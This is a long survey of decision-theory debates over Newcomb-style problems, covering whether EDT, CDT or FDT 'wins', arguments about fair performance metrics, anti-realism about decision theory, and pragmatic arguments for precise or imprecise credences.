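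Followers of EDT sometimes need the unequal-opportunity reply themselves. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, who have just been on a game show. In an earlier round, each contestant saw two transparent cups. The right cup held $10, and the left cup held $100 if a predictor had expected the contestant to take only the left one. Fred saw the $100, took it, and left the $10. Erica and Chloe both found the left cup empty. Erica agrees that Fred was foolish to leave the $10, although he went home richer than she did. She says it is unfair to compare them because Fred faced a different choice.

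Erica and Chloe both think some comparisons of winnings are unfair. Erica thinks two people face the same choice if they have the same options, beliefs and values. Chloe thinks they must also have the same money in front of them, and she spends the rest of the conversation trying to turn that idea into a measure.

### Gallow's long runs

Erica scores a choice by the average return someone would get from making it repeatedly. Chloe accepts the method but wants both players to face the same series of games. She first suggests filling the boxes as often as she currently expects them to be full. Erica points out that this frequency depends on what Chloe is likely to do. If t is the probability that Chloe will two-box, the probability that the box is full is 90% − 80% × t, which ranges from 10% to 90%.

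Chloe therefore uses the probabilities she would have after choosing. Gallow writes CER(A | B) for the expected return of act A in the long run faced by people who choose B. K stands for a way things might be that the agent can't affect, and V for the value of the result:

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A and K)

The choice of B determines how often each state occurs, and the formula gives the average return from doing A at those frequencies. The opaque box is full 90% of the time in the one-boxer's long run and 10% of the time in the two-boxer's. With $1,000 in the clear box, the averages are as follows.

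| | In the one-boxer's long run | In the two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-boxing | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 she makes in her long run with the $101,000 Chloe makes in hers. Chloe thinks it is fair to compare choices only within the same long run. By her rule, a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the long run of the person who made it. One-boxing is therefore irrational, because two-boxing would have earned $901,000 in the one-boxer's long run. Two-boxing is not, because one-boxing would have earned only $100,000 in the two-boxer's.

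### Why equalizing opportunities breaks down

Erica responds with another round of the game show. The contestant faces two closed doors, one black and one white, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time has already put $100 behind the door it expects the contestant not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in those same rounds. Chloe's rule therefore makes it irrational to open the black door. Because the doors are symmetrical, the rule makes opening the white door irrational too.

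Chloe doesn't want to say that there is no rational choice, so she proposes to judge strategies, which can assign a probability to each option. Her own strategy is to open each door half the time. The predictor will then expect black and white equally often, and she calculates that any strategy, including hers, would average $50 in the long run against those predictions.

Erica finds a mistake in the calculation. The predictor can still foresee which door Chloe will open on each occasion, so Chloe finds the money only 20% of the time and averages $20. Someone who opened the black door every time would average $50 in that long run, because the predictor expects black only half the time. Chloe's mixed strategy therefore also fails by her own rule.

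In general, Chloe can give two players the same opportunities only by holding the predictions fixed. But predictions that are right 80% of the time about one player can't always be right 80% of the time about another who chooses differently. Equalizing the money gives one player an accurate predictor and the other an inaccurate one, which is also unfair.

Chloe tries to fix this by treating everyone as unpredictable. When she scores a strategy, she assumes her choice is unrelated to the prediction, even though she knows it is related. Erica tests the idea on a round with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time in this game.

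If Chloe is certain to take X, she should think that X is worth $10 on average, which is less than the $20 in Y. If she is certain to take Y, she should think that X is worth $90. The envelopes look equally good to her when her probability of taking X is 7/8, because the predictor then expects her to take Y 20% of the time, which makes X worth $20. If she were unpredictable, taking X on 7/8 of occasions would average $20, the same as any other strategy in that long run. But she is predictable, so her real average is:

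(7/8 × 10% × $100) + (1/8 × $20) = $8.75 + $2.50 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time and averages $20. Chloe can't blame her lower winnings on her opportunities, because Y always holds $20 and she could have taken it every time in her own long run of games. Her strategy looks good only when she scores it by a series of games she knows she will never play. She admits this, and is briefly tempted to say that rational choice has no connection with riches.

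### Wealth and wealth creation

At the end of the paper, Chloe gives up trying to put two players in the same long run. She allows each of them to be judged in her own, but changes what she counts. Someone's winnings combine what the predictor gave her with what she added by choosing as she did, and Chloe wants to count only what she added. The measure is the difference between what an act earns and what the alternative would have earned in the same long run:

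Wealth created by A = CER(A | A) − CER(not-A | A)

A negative figure means money was squandered. Chloe's final proposal is that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have created more wealth, or squandered less, in its own long run.

| Choice | Average winnings | Average for the alternative in the same long run | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
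| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Black door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| White door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

The new rule deals with the doors case because either choice squanders $60, so neither is worse than the other. Chloe thinks we can forgive people for squandering money when they can't avoid it. One-boxing is different because it squanders $1,000 when another choice would squander nothing. Chloe accepts that the new rule also recommends taking envelope X every time, which averages $10 while Erica averages $20. She says that creating wealth, rather than having it, is the sign of rationality, so the world can predictably reward irrational people and punish rational ones. When Erica asks her again why she isn't rich, Chloe asks why Erica lost so much money.

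The proposal makes the causalist's complaint precise, but it has a drawback. Gallow stipulates that both women value every dollar equally and that neither also wants to be the source of her dollars. Someone who takes X can foresee that she will end up with half as much as someone who takes Y, and her consolation is a good score on a quantity that she doesn't want for its own sake. Chloe's best answer is that the score measures how much of her money is due to her, and that her choice can be responsible only for that part.

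The problem with the doors also partly remains. Taking Y squanders $70 because X would have averaged $90 in the same long run. But only a player the predictor got wrong nine times in ten could have averaged $90. Erica therefore scores worse under the rule for failing to match the winnings of a player who surprises the predictor, which neither she nor Chloe can reliably do.

### Games in which followers of EDT end up poorer

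Lewis looked for a game in which one-boxers would envy two-boxers' winnings, and concluded that there wasn't one. Several philosophers have since tried to construct one, because anyone who defends EDT by pointing to winnings should be embarrassed if its followers win less.

Wells starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player sees into the opaque box unless she pays to keep it shut. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, which is evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she wins $900,000 on average if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does. With any smaller fee, she ends up richer on average than a follower of CDT, even though paying not to look seems absurd. Wells therefore wanted a game in which everyone has an equal chance of the prize.

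In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin settles whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. After the coin toss, a predictor guesses whether she will pay and sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
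- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If a follower of EDT sees the light on, paying the $3,000 is proof that the box contains the check, so she would gain $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill, and she would gain about $2,667 on average. If she sees the light off, she would lose about $3,667 on average by paying, and taking the box for free is proof that she will lose $4,000. So she would pay the $3,000 whatever she saw. Before looking, she can tell that this is a bad plan, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000 a game. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free regardless, and gains an average of $1,000.

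The coin gives each player the check half the time, so the follower of EDT can't complain of worse luck. She could complain that she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't commit either, and doesn't need to.

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) defends EDT by arguing that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. Four possible problems can be built from the example, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the players expect to do different things after seeing the light, so they don't begin with the same evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that the players therefore aren't facing the same problem. Weatherson disagrees because players also start with different evidence in Newcomb's problem,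 where one-boxers expect the box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also makes the comparison that favors one-boxers unfair.

Weatherson's own game, in which a demon guesses how a coin landed from Chooser's announcement, doesn't rely on such a difference. Players choose differently only after tails, and they all have the same beliefs then because everyone announces Up after heads. If the demon has predicted Up, announcing Up is worth 34 and Down 22. If it has predicted Down, Up is worth 40 and Down 44. By Gallow's measure, Up creates 12 and Down creates 4, so his followers announce Up and end up richer than followers of EDT, even though the same rule sends Chloe to the poorer envelope.

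Not every version of CDT does better in this game. Weatherson distinguishes four families of causal theory, which agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about what to do after tails. A player who followed Arntzenius's or Johan Gustafsson's theory would announce Down and end up no richer than a follower of EDT, who would do the same. Jack Spencer's and Melissa Fusco's theories permit either announcement, and Joyce's advice depends on what the player expected, at the start of her deliberation, to announce. Anyone who claims that CDT does better or worse in a game like this has to specify which causal theory they mean.

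Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case that shows EDT to be foolish without depending on strange predictors. Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers consider what an act is evidence of and not just what it causes. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think Newcomb's problem proves him right, since followers of FDT also one-box, for other reasons.

In their case, John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, he sees a light in each of two rounds. After tails the light is red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and after heads these odds are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His memory of each round is then erased, and he is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red. Now he sees red. Followers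 of CDT and FDT keep the dollar, because paying cannot change how the coin landed, but a follower of EDT pays.

To see why, suppose 100 of 200 prisoners face torture. If none of them pay, they see 180 red lights before torture and 20 before release, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If they all pay, the rigged devices add nine red lights to each group, so 189 of 218 red lights, or about 86.7%, come before torture. Paying is therefore good news for a prisoner looking at a red light, although 100 of the 200 are tortured either way. Some philosophers think John learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case he has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this objection by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so that he never has the same experience twice.

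Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT here, since people who pay are a dollar or two poorer and no safer. This case is stronger than Wells's in one respect, because the payers don't tend to get any better outcome. They admit that some modified versions of EDT would probably not recommend paying, but their target is the classic theory.

It isn't clear how much stories like this prove by making a theory look silly. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019) is a short play written to make both sides look silly. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in special electrical outlets and getting shocks. Each outlet runs on a prediction of whether it will be touched. If the prediction is yes, the outlet shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If the prediction is no, it plays a pleasant melody when touched and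 never gives a shock. Professor Evidentia gets ready to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good, because a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia would hold back today. When the visitor tries to tell her whether the shocks happened, she covers her ears.

The visitor thinks both professors are mad, but the two situations have the same structure, and few decision theorists accept a rule on which both professors are wrong. Elga thinks that the details of the stories mislead our intuitions in at least one of them, and that anyone who defends CDT or EDT needs to explain where the opposing intuition comes from.

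### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have left with more than $1,000. A follower of CDT who pays to enter a losing game when she could have walked away does not have that excuse. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents such a game. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

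Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses an average of 25 cents on the $1 price. A follower of EDT therefore buys nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in place. He can take at most one box, so the seller must have expected him to leave at least one, and that box contains $3. His credences that each box is full must add up to at least 100%, so he gives at least one box a 50% chance or better. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

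Unequal opportunity does not explain the buyer's loss. He always has a full box in front of him but usually picks the other one. The person who buys nothing has even better opportunities, since the seller usually expects her to refuse and fills both boxes. A causalist could criticize her for passing up a $2 profit, but she still does better than the buyer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty. He expects to lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

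Some causalists might reply that nobody could predict them well enough, but a seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will value a box at 5 cents or more above its price, and the seller will make an average of 5.5 cents on each sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people playing rock-paper-scissors are predictable enough for this, and that a seller with the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict it perfectly. If the buyer tosses a coin to choose a box, the seller can watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes when she sees one.

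Other causalists might accept the sure loss as an ordinary effect of choosing at different times. Followers of CDT already change their minds about Newcomb's problem, since they would pay to commit to one-boxing before the prediction and then two-box after it. Followers of EDT do something similar when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that these changes may be harmless, because in the meantime the agent loses her influence over the box or learns what is in it. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer's view of Tuesday's choice changes only because it has become his present choice.

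The most detailed causal reply, in Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, changes the theory. Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer use the credences he had before he started to deliberate. Schwarz thinks a choice should look best at the moment of choosing. As the buyer leans toward one box, he should come to think it is empty, so he can't rationally settle on it. He can't settle on refusing either, because then both boxes would probably be full, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer picks the full box about half the time, makes an average of 50 cents, and does better than the follower of EDT.

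If the seller can foresee what the buyer will do, no option is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that refusing is still better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality offers no guidance here. In that case, a buyer who knows on Monday that he is likely to buy a box on Tuesday would be right to pay the 20 cents. This reply saves the theory from the loss by limiting where it applies, and the cases it gives up involve agents whose decisions others can predict, the kind of agent that Newcomb's problem is about.

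Oesterheld and Conitzer call their game a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they describe a revision of CDT that would survive it. A buyer who can't settle on one set of credences might consider several and judge each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. For each box, at least one set makes it probable that the box is empty, so he buys nothing. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on every set. Some two-boxers also reject the principle behind that last step, that an agent should always choose an act that does better however the things she can't affect turn out. Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to it in *Why Take Both Boxes?* and defend two-boxing by a different argument about guidance and actual value.

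Schwarz also discusses a harder case that Gallow published in 2021. You choose box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box you will end up with. It has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. If you hold A and expect to keep it, B probably contains $100. If you expect to swap, A probably contains the debt and B is probably empty. Either way B is worth $100 more than A, so a follower of CDT pays the $60 and usually ends up with an empty box. A follower of EDT keeps the box she has and breaks even.

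Schwarz thinks followers of CDT can complain that they have worse options in this game, and he says Gallow disagrees. His reason is that if we watched many people play, we would see that those who are going to swap start with a box containing a debt, while those who are going to keep their box start with an empty one. He concedes that the options at the first stage are, strictly speaking, no worse for followers of CDT, and he calls the disadvantage more subtle than the one in Newcomb's problem. But every game in this literature that costs followers of CDT money contains a predictor who treats people differently according to what they will do. If that is enough to make a comparison unfair, no loss in such a game could count against CDT.

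## The view that every metric already contains a decision theory

In Gallow's dialogue, whenever Erica presses Chloe to say which comparison of winnings would be fair, Chloe falls back on another familiar version of CDT. Caspar Oesterheld's blog essay *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* suggests why. Oesterheld argues that decision theorists have no agreed metric for comparing theories, so they cannot show that one theory outperforms another even in a single problem. He thinks finding such a metric is "probably just as hard as settling on a decision theory".

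Oesterheld calls the search for a metric "decision theory-complete", adapting a term from computer science. A problem is complete for a class if a solution to it would yield solutions to every other problem in the class. Similarly, he thinks anyone who had either the right metric or the right decision theory could fairly easily work out the other.

A causalist who complains about unequal opportunities believes that a fair comparison exists and that two-boxers win it. Oesterheld's more radical claim implies that one-boxers and two-boxers each win the comparison that suits their own theory, and that choosing between the comparisons repeats the original dispute.

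### From metrics to theories

Each of these three ways to score a choice leads to a different theory. U is the agent's utility, E is an average weighted by her credences, and U(a) is the utility she would get by doing a if everything a does not cause stayed as it is.

- **Conditional average:** E(U | A = a), the average payoff among people who do a and have the same information as the agent. Someone who picks the act with the highest conditional average is following EDT.
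- **Switching gain:** E(U(a)) − E(U(b)), the average amount people would gain by doing a instead of b with the contents of the boxes fixed. Someone who picks the act that no switch would improve is following CDT.
- **Policy average:** E₀(U | policy), the average payoff of everyone who has a given policy, where E₀ uses the credences they had before they observed anything. Someone who picks the policy with the highest average is following an updateless theory. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, is a theory of this kind.

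*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes how EDT and CDT differ formally. EDT conditions on the action, while CDT uses a calculus developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which we cut the links between the action and its causes, set the action by hand, and work out the effects. The paper also considers a framework in which a problem's description must include the probabilities that go with each act. Newcomb's problem does not fit this framework because it is unclear which probabilities to write down. The problem specifies how accurate the predictor is, but not whether to let the prediction vary when we compare the two acts.

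Soares and Fallenstein reach a similar conclusion by considering what an artificial agent would need. Even if its designers gave it the right preferences and had it maximize expected utility, it would still lack a definition of the best action. It also needs a method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of preferences and method an "optimization target".

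Two-boxers sometimes say they do not need a metric because two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning it pays more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only restates CDT. If we let the prediction vary with the agent's procedure, one-boxing dominates. If we compare conditional averages, abstaining "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral criterion and prefer utility achieved, but one of their own puzzles shows that this measure is not neutral either.

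### XOR blackmail

The puzzle is a domestic version of the letter that Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading agent received. XOR is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose the chance of this is 1%. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

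- The house has termites.
- The homeowner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and another 10,000 would refuse.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 9,900 | 100 |
| Average loss among those who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss over the whole group | $10,990 | $10,000 |

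Among people who get letters, payers do far better than refusers, so a follower of EDT who gets one will pay. Over the whole group, though, refusers do better by $990. Paying doesn't protect anyone's house. Payers do better among letter recipients because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses have termites, so the two groups' houses differed before he wrote.

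The switching gain also favors refusing. A payer who received a letter would have saved $1,000 by refusing, while a refuser who received one lost $1,000,000 and would have lost $1,001,000 by paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the rational move is to refuse. But they define utility achieved as the average that agents get if they face a dilemma repeatedly, and their description of this dilemma ends with the agent holding the letter. If facing the dilemma means holding the letter, payers achieve much more utility than refusers. Refusers do better only if we start counting before the predictor sends any letters and include everyone who heard the rumor. That may well be the right way to count, but it needs a separate argument.

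Two people can make the same choice but disagree about how to score it. Followers of CDT and FDT, for example, both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose each of them has termites and has received the letter, and a friend asks what would have happened if she had paid. The follower of CDT says that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which means that the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The follower of FDT says that the letter would never have come.

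### The anti-realist conclusion

If every metric favors the theory it came from, there may be no fact about which theory is better. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* defends this conclusion by listing eight things that calling one theory better than another might mean. One is that following the theory would give better results if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. CDT wins on this reading, because the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle. Another is that the actual people who tend to choose as the theory recommends do better, which makes EDT the winner more or less by definition.

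Other readings concern agents who have adopted the theory, miracles at the time the agent's makeup was fixed, and programmers who write agents to reason in a certain way. These can also give different rankings, for example if a demon punishes agents for their own theory or for their programmer's. The essay argues that once we have chosen a reading, we can deduce which theory wins, leaving nothing to debate. On this view, decision theorists are arguing about something like the best programming language, though they think it is more like the structure of benzene.

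The essay argues against relying on our ordinary sense of a good choice to pick out one of the eight readings. Its example is "Floating Decision Theory", which advises a man who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. He would prefer floating to falling, but he can't float, so the theory deserves no credit for its advice. The essay claims that Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, because an agent whose choice the predictor can reliably foresee is physically unable to choose anything else. This comparison is weak when the predictor is right only 90% of the time, since one player in ten then chooses something other than what was predicted. The essay also concedes that, apart from quantum randomness, the laws of physics constrain every real choice in the same way.

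The essay presents its case against there being facts about which theory is best as a strong presumption, not a proof. Oesterheld's claim doesn't prove it either, since two problems can be equally hard and both have solutions. Getting from his claim to anti-realism also requires showing that nothing favors one metric over the others.

A commenter on the essay doubts this and compares decision theory to chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists once classified materials in their own ways, and they might reasonably have concluded that no classification was best. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules. Probability theory may have been a similar discovery about choice, and others may follow. Another commenter replies that modern chemistry was better for a purpose, such as making useful materials. An anti-realist can agree that one decision theory is better for a given purpose, and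 denies only that one is better independently of any purpose.

However, the player in Newcomb's problem does have a purpose, which is to get money. The anti-realist has to say that even the player's question, "Which choice will get me more?", has no single meaning. This is harder to accept than the claim that philosophers have been talking past each other, but the conditional average and the switching gain are both natural ways to make the question precise.

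A third commenter thinks the essay overlooks a bigger ambiguity, in the word "outcomes". Someone who trades a sedan for a motorcycle, trades the motorcycle for a sports car, and then sells the sports car might lose $15 overall, but he got to enjoy driving all three. People can also care about how they make decisions, such as how risky or complicated their method is. If they do, the best procedure may vary from person to person even after everyone agrees on what to hold fixed.

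### Whether a metric can have independent support

A metric that favors a theory can still be a good reason to accept the theory. The premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion, and the argument is useful if we have some other reason to believe the premises. Someone might be more confident about how to measure success than about how many boxes to take. Greene tries to support a metric this way by arguing that rationality should not be a hindrance.

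We can also test metrics against cases. A reader who is unsure about Newcomb's problem may be quite sure that the homeowner should refuse to pay. If so, she can't accept the conditional average as a general measure of success. She therefore can't rely on the simplest form of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which compares the conditional averages of one-boxers and two-boxers. She could still take one box, but would need to defend the choice by its policy average or in some other way.

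Some cases raise doubts about a metric even for someone who has no view about decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose nearly everyone takes the $1. The few who take the $100 have been hit by a ray and end up $900 down, so the conditional average is higher for taking $1. If nearly everyone takes the $100 instead, the few who take the $1 have been hit and end up $999 down, so the conditional average is higher for taking $100. The metric therefore ranks whatever most people do as the better choice, even though people in the second population end up about $99 richer on average.

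The switching gain has a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a version of an example from Gibbard and Harper. A woman meets Death in Damascus and learns that he will come for her tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Whichever she chooses, she would have gained by switching, given where Death actually went. If she stays, she would have been $999,000 better off in Aleppo, and if she flees, she would have been $1,001,000 better off in Damascus.

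Causal decision theorists have added rules for cases like this. Under one that Joyce endorses, the agent deliberates until she is 50.05% likely to stay, when the two cities look equally good to her. Suppose someone then offers her a random coin for $1. If she lets the coin decide, Death can't foresee where she will go, and she has a real 50% chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that she would turn the coin down, because by her own measure an unaided choice is already worth as much as the toss, even though she knows Death has foreseen that choice.

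*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) objects to both metrics on more general grounds. Both metrics compare acts, but a metric for decision theories should compare the theories that produce the acts, and should apply to all of them in the same way. In the paper's example, a legislator can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education or regulation. She should ask how much utility would result if she set the whole population's decision theory to d, which the paper writes as E(U(d)). In the cosmic ray problem, she would choose a theory whose followers take the $100. In Damascus, she would choose one whose followers stay where they are and save $1,000.

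This metric is clear and doesn't depend on how the followers of a theory reason. But according to the paper, the right metric depends on whose perspective we adopt, and the legislator's perspective is very different from that of someone with two boxes in front of her. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Two players each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players are strangers and neither can learn anything about the other's choice from her own. A legislator who made everyone cooperate instead of defect would raise the average payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. But a player who cooperated while everyone else defected would lose $1,000 in every game. A rule that is good for the population can therefore score well on the legislator's metric even if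 it is bad for the person who adopts it.

### Whether one procedure could win on every metric

The dispute over metrics would matter less if one procedure scored best on every reasonable metric. This happens in many ordinary decisions, such as whether to study for an exam, but not in the problems that divide decision theorists.

| Problem | Conditional average | Switching gain | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
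| Newcomb's problem | One-box: $900,000 against $101,000 | Two-box: $1,000 better | One-box: $900,000 against $101,000 |
| Transparent version, on seeing the million | Take both: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 | Take both: $1,000 better | Leave the $1,000: $900,100 against $101,000 |
| XOR blackmail, on getting the letter | Pay: lose $1,000 against $1,000,000 | Refuse: $1,000 better | Refuse: lose $10,000 against $10,990 |

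In each problem, two of the metrics rank the same choice highest, but the pair differs each time. Following the majority would mean one-boxing, taking both transparent boxes, and refusing to pay. No follower of EDT, CDT or FDT would make all three choices.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who chooses policies should never do worse than one who reacts to what she has seen, because the first can always imitate the second, while the second can't always imitate the first. The argument is correct for policy averages, since the best available policy can't have a lower average than any other, but it doesn't show that the agent who chooses policies does better by other metrics. For example, a homeowner who refuses because refusing is the best policy still belongs, once she has received the letter, to the group that loses $1,000,000.

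There may also be no procedure that wins in every problem, even if everyone agrees to count dollars. According to Weatherson, for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case where one does better on average than the other. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a recipe for such cases. Call the theory under test XDT. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the other box gets $1,000.

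The game doesn't need a predictor, only someone who can work out what XDT recommends. The boxes also have the same contents for every player, so XDT's followers can't blame unequal opportunities. One might defend XDT's recommendation of the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But followers of a rival theory who take the opaque box and leave with $2,000 don't seem to have made a mistake either. Skalse points out that the rational choice would then depend, rather oddly, on which theory a person already follows.

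Skalse thinks a better reply may be that the players face different problems. They have the same options and see the same things, but if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about what they will do and what it would mean. If two people face the same problem only when their beliefs match, the game does not show that any theory loses to a rival. But as with Wells's coin toss, that standard would also rule out comparing what one-boxers and two-boxers win in Newcomb's problem, at least if they know which theory they follow.

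## The view that performance is only a proxy

People who agree on how to score Newcomb's problem can still disagree about how far to trust the predictor, or about whether the score measures anything they care about. Clifton and DiGiovanni wrote *Winning isn't enough* because many of their colleagues in AI safety tried to settle such disagreements by asking which norm of rationality "wins". They accept Oesterheld's claim that there is no neutral metric for comparing decision theories, and they doubt that there is one for norms about what to believe.

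They call a principle pragmatic if it requires ways of forming beliefs or making decisions to perform well in some sense. They argue that anyone who relies only on such principles faces a dilemma. If performing well means only something modest, such as never choosing a certain loss, almost any beliefs and choices qualify. If it means something more demanding, such as having a good track record, it is no longer what the agent ultimately values, and we need further assumptions to connect the two. They consider four readings of "winning" and argue that each runs into this dilemma.

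### Avoiding sure losses

Suppose Ana is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She has spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and use it to argue that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. Similar arguments show that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap until she was back where she started, with less money.

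Roughly, complete class theorems from statistics show that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some set of credences.

| Stock | Takings if it rains | Takings if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $100 | $0 |
| Ice cream | $0 | $100 |
| Newspapers | $60 | $60 |
| Maps | $40 | $40 |

If the trader tosses a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream, she can expect $50 whatever the weather, so the coin toss dominates maps. Maps are also not the best choice at any credence in rain, because either umbrellas or ice cream always has an expected value of at least $50. Newspapers are not dominated, and they are the best choice for someone whose credence in rain is between 40% and 60%.

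A trader who sells newspapers therefore acts as if she were about 50% confident of rain. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this tells us little. She might sell newspapers because her mother did, and never think about the weather. The theorem shows that some credence would fit her behavior, but not that she has that credence, or that she ought to write one down and calculate with it. It also doesn't show which credence is reasonable. Some credence would fit even a trader who sells ice cream under a black sky, because ice cream would be the best choice for somebody who was sure of sunshine.

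### Imprecise credences

The modest reading matters to Clifton and DiGiovanni because many people think it supports precise probabilities. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we must always be able to say that one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. If sometimes we can't, we can represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Maximality, a common rule for such an agent, permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected utility on every probability in the set.

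Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that perfect rationality requires precise credences. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Someone with a precise credence in rain will take A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she will take at least one. But if her credence covers the range from 20% to 80%, each bet is worth between −$5 and $10 to her. Maximality then lets her refuse each bet when it is offered, and so miss a certain $5.

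She can avoid this by judging whole plans instead of single bets. Refusing both bets is worth $5 less than taking both under every probability in her set, so she rules out refusing both and must take B if she has turned down A. Dynamic Strong Maximality is a rule of this kind, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives formal conditions under which an agent who follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Several plans usually remain, and she can choose among them on other grounds. If she chooses by the worst case, for example, she will take both bets. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that avoiding sure losses does not require precise credences.

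Even if Elga were right, the agent would still need to know which precise credence to have. Elga notes that his thesis does not imply that only one set of probabilities is rational for a given body of evidence.

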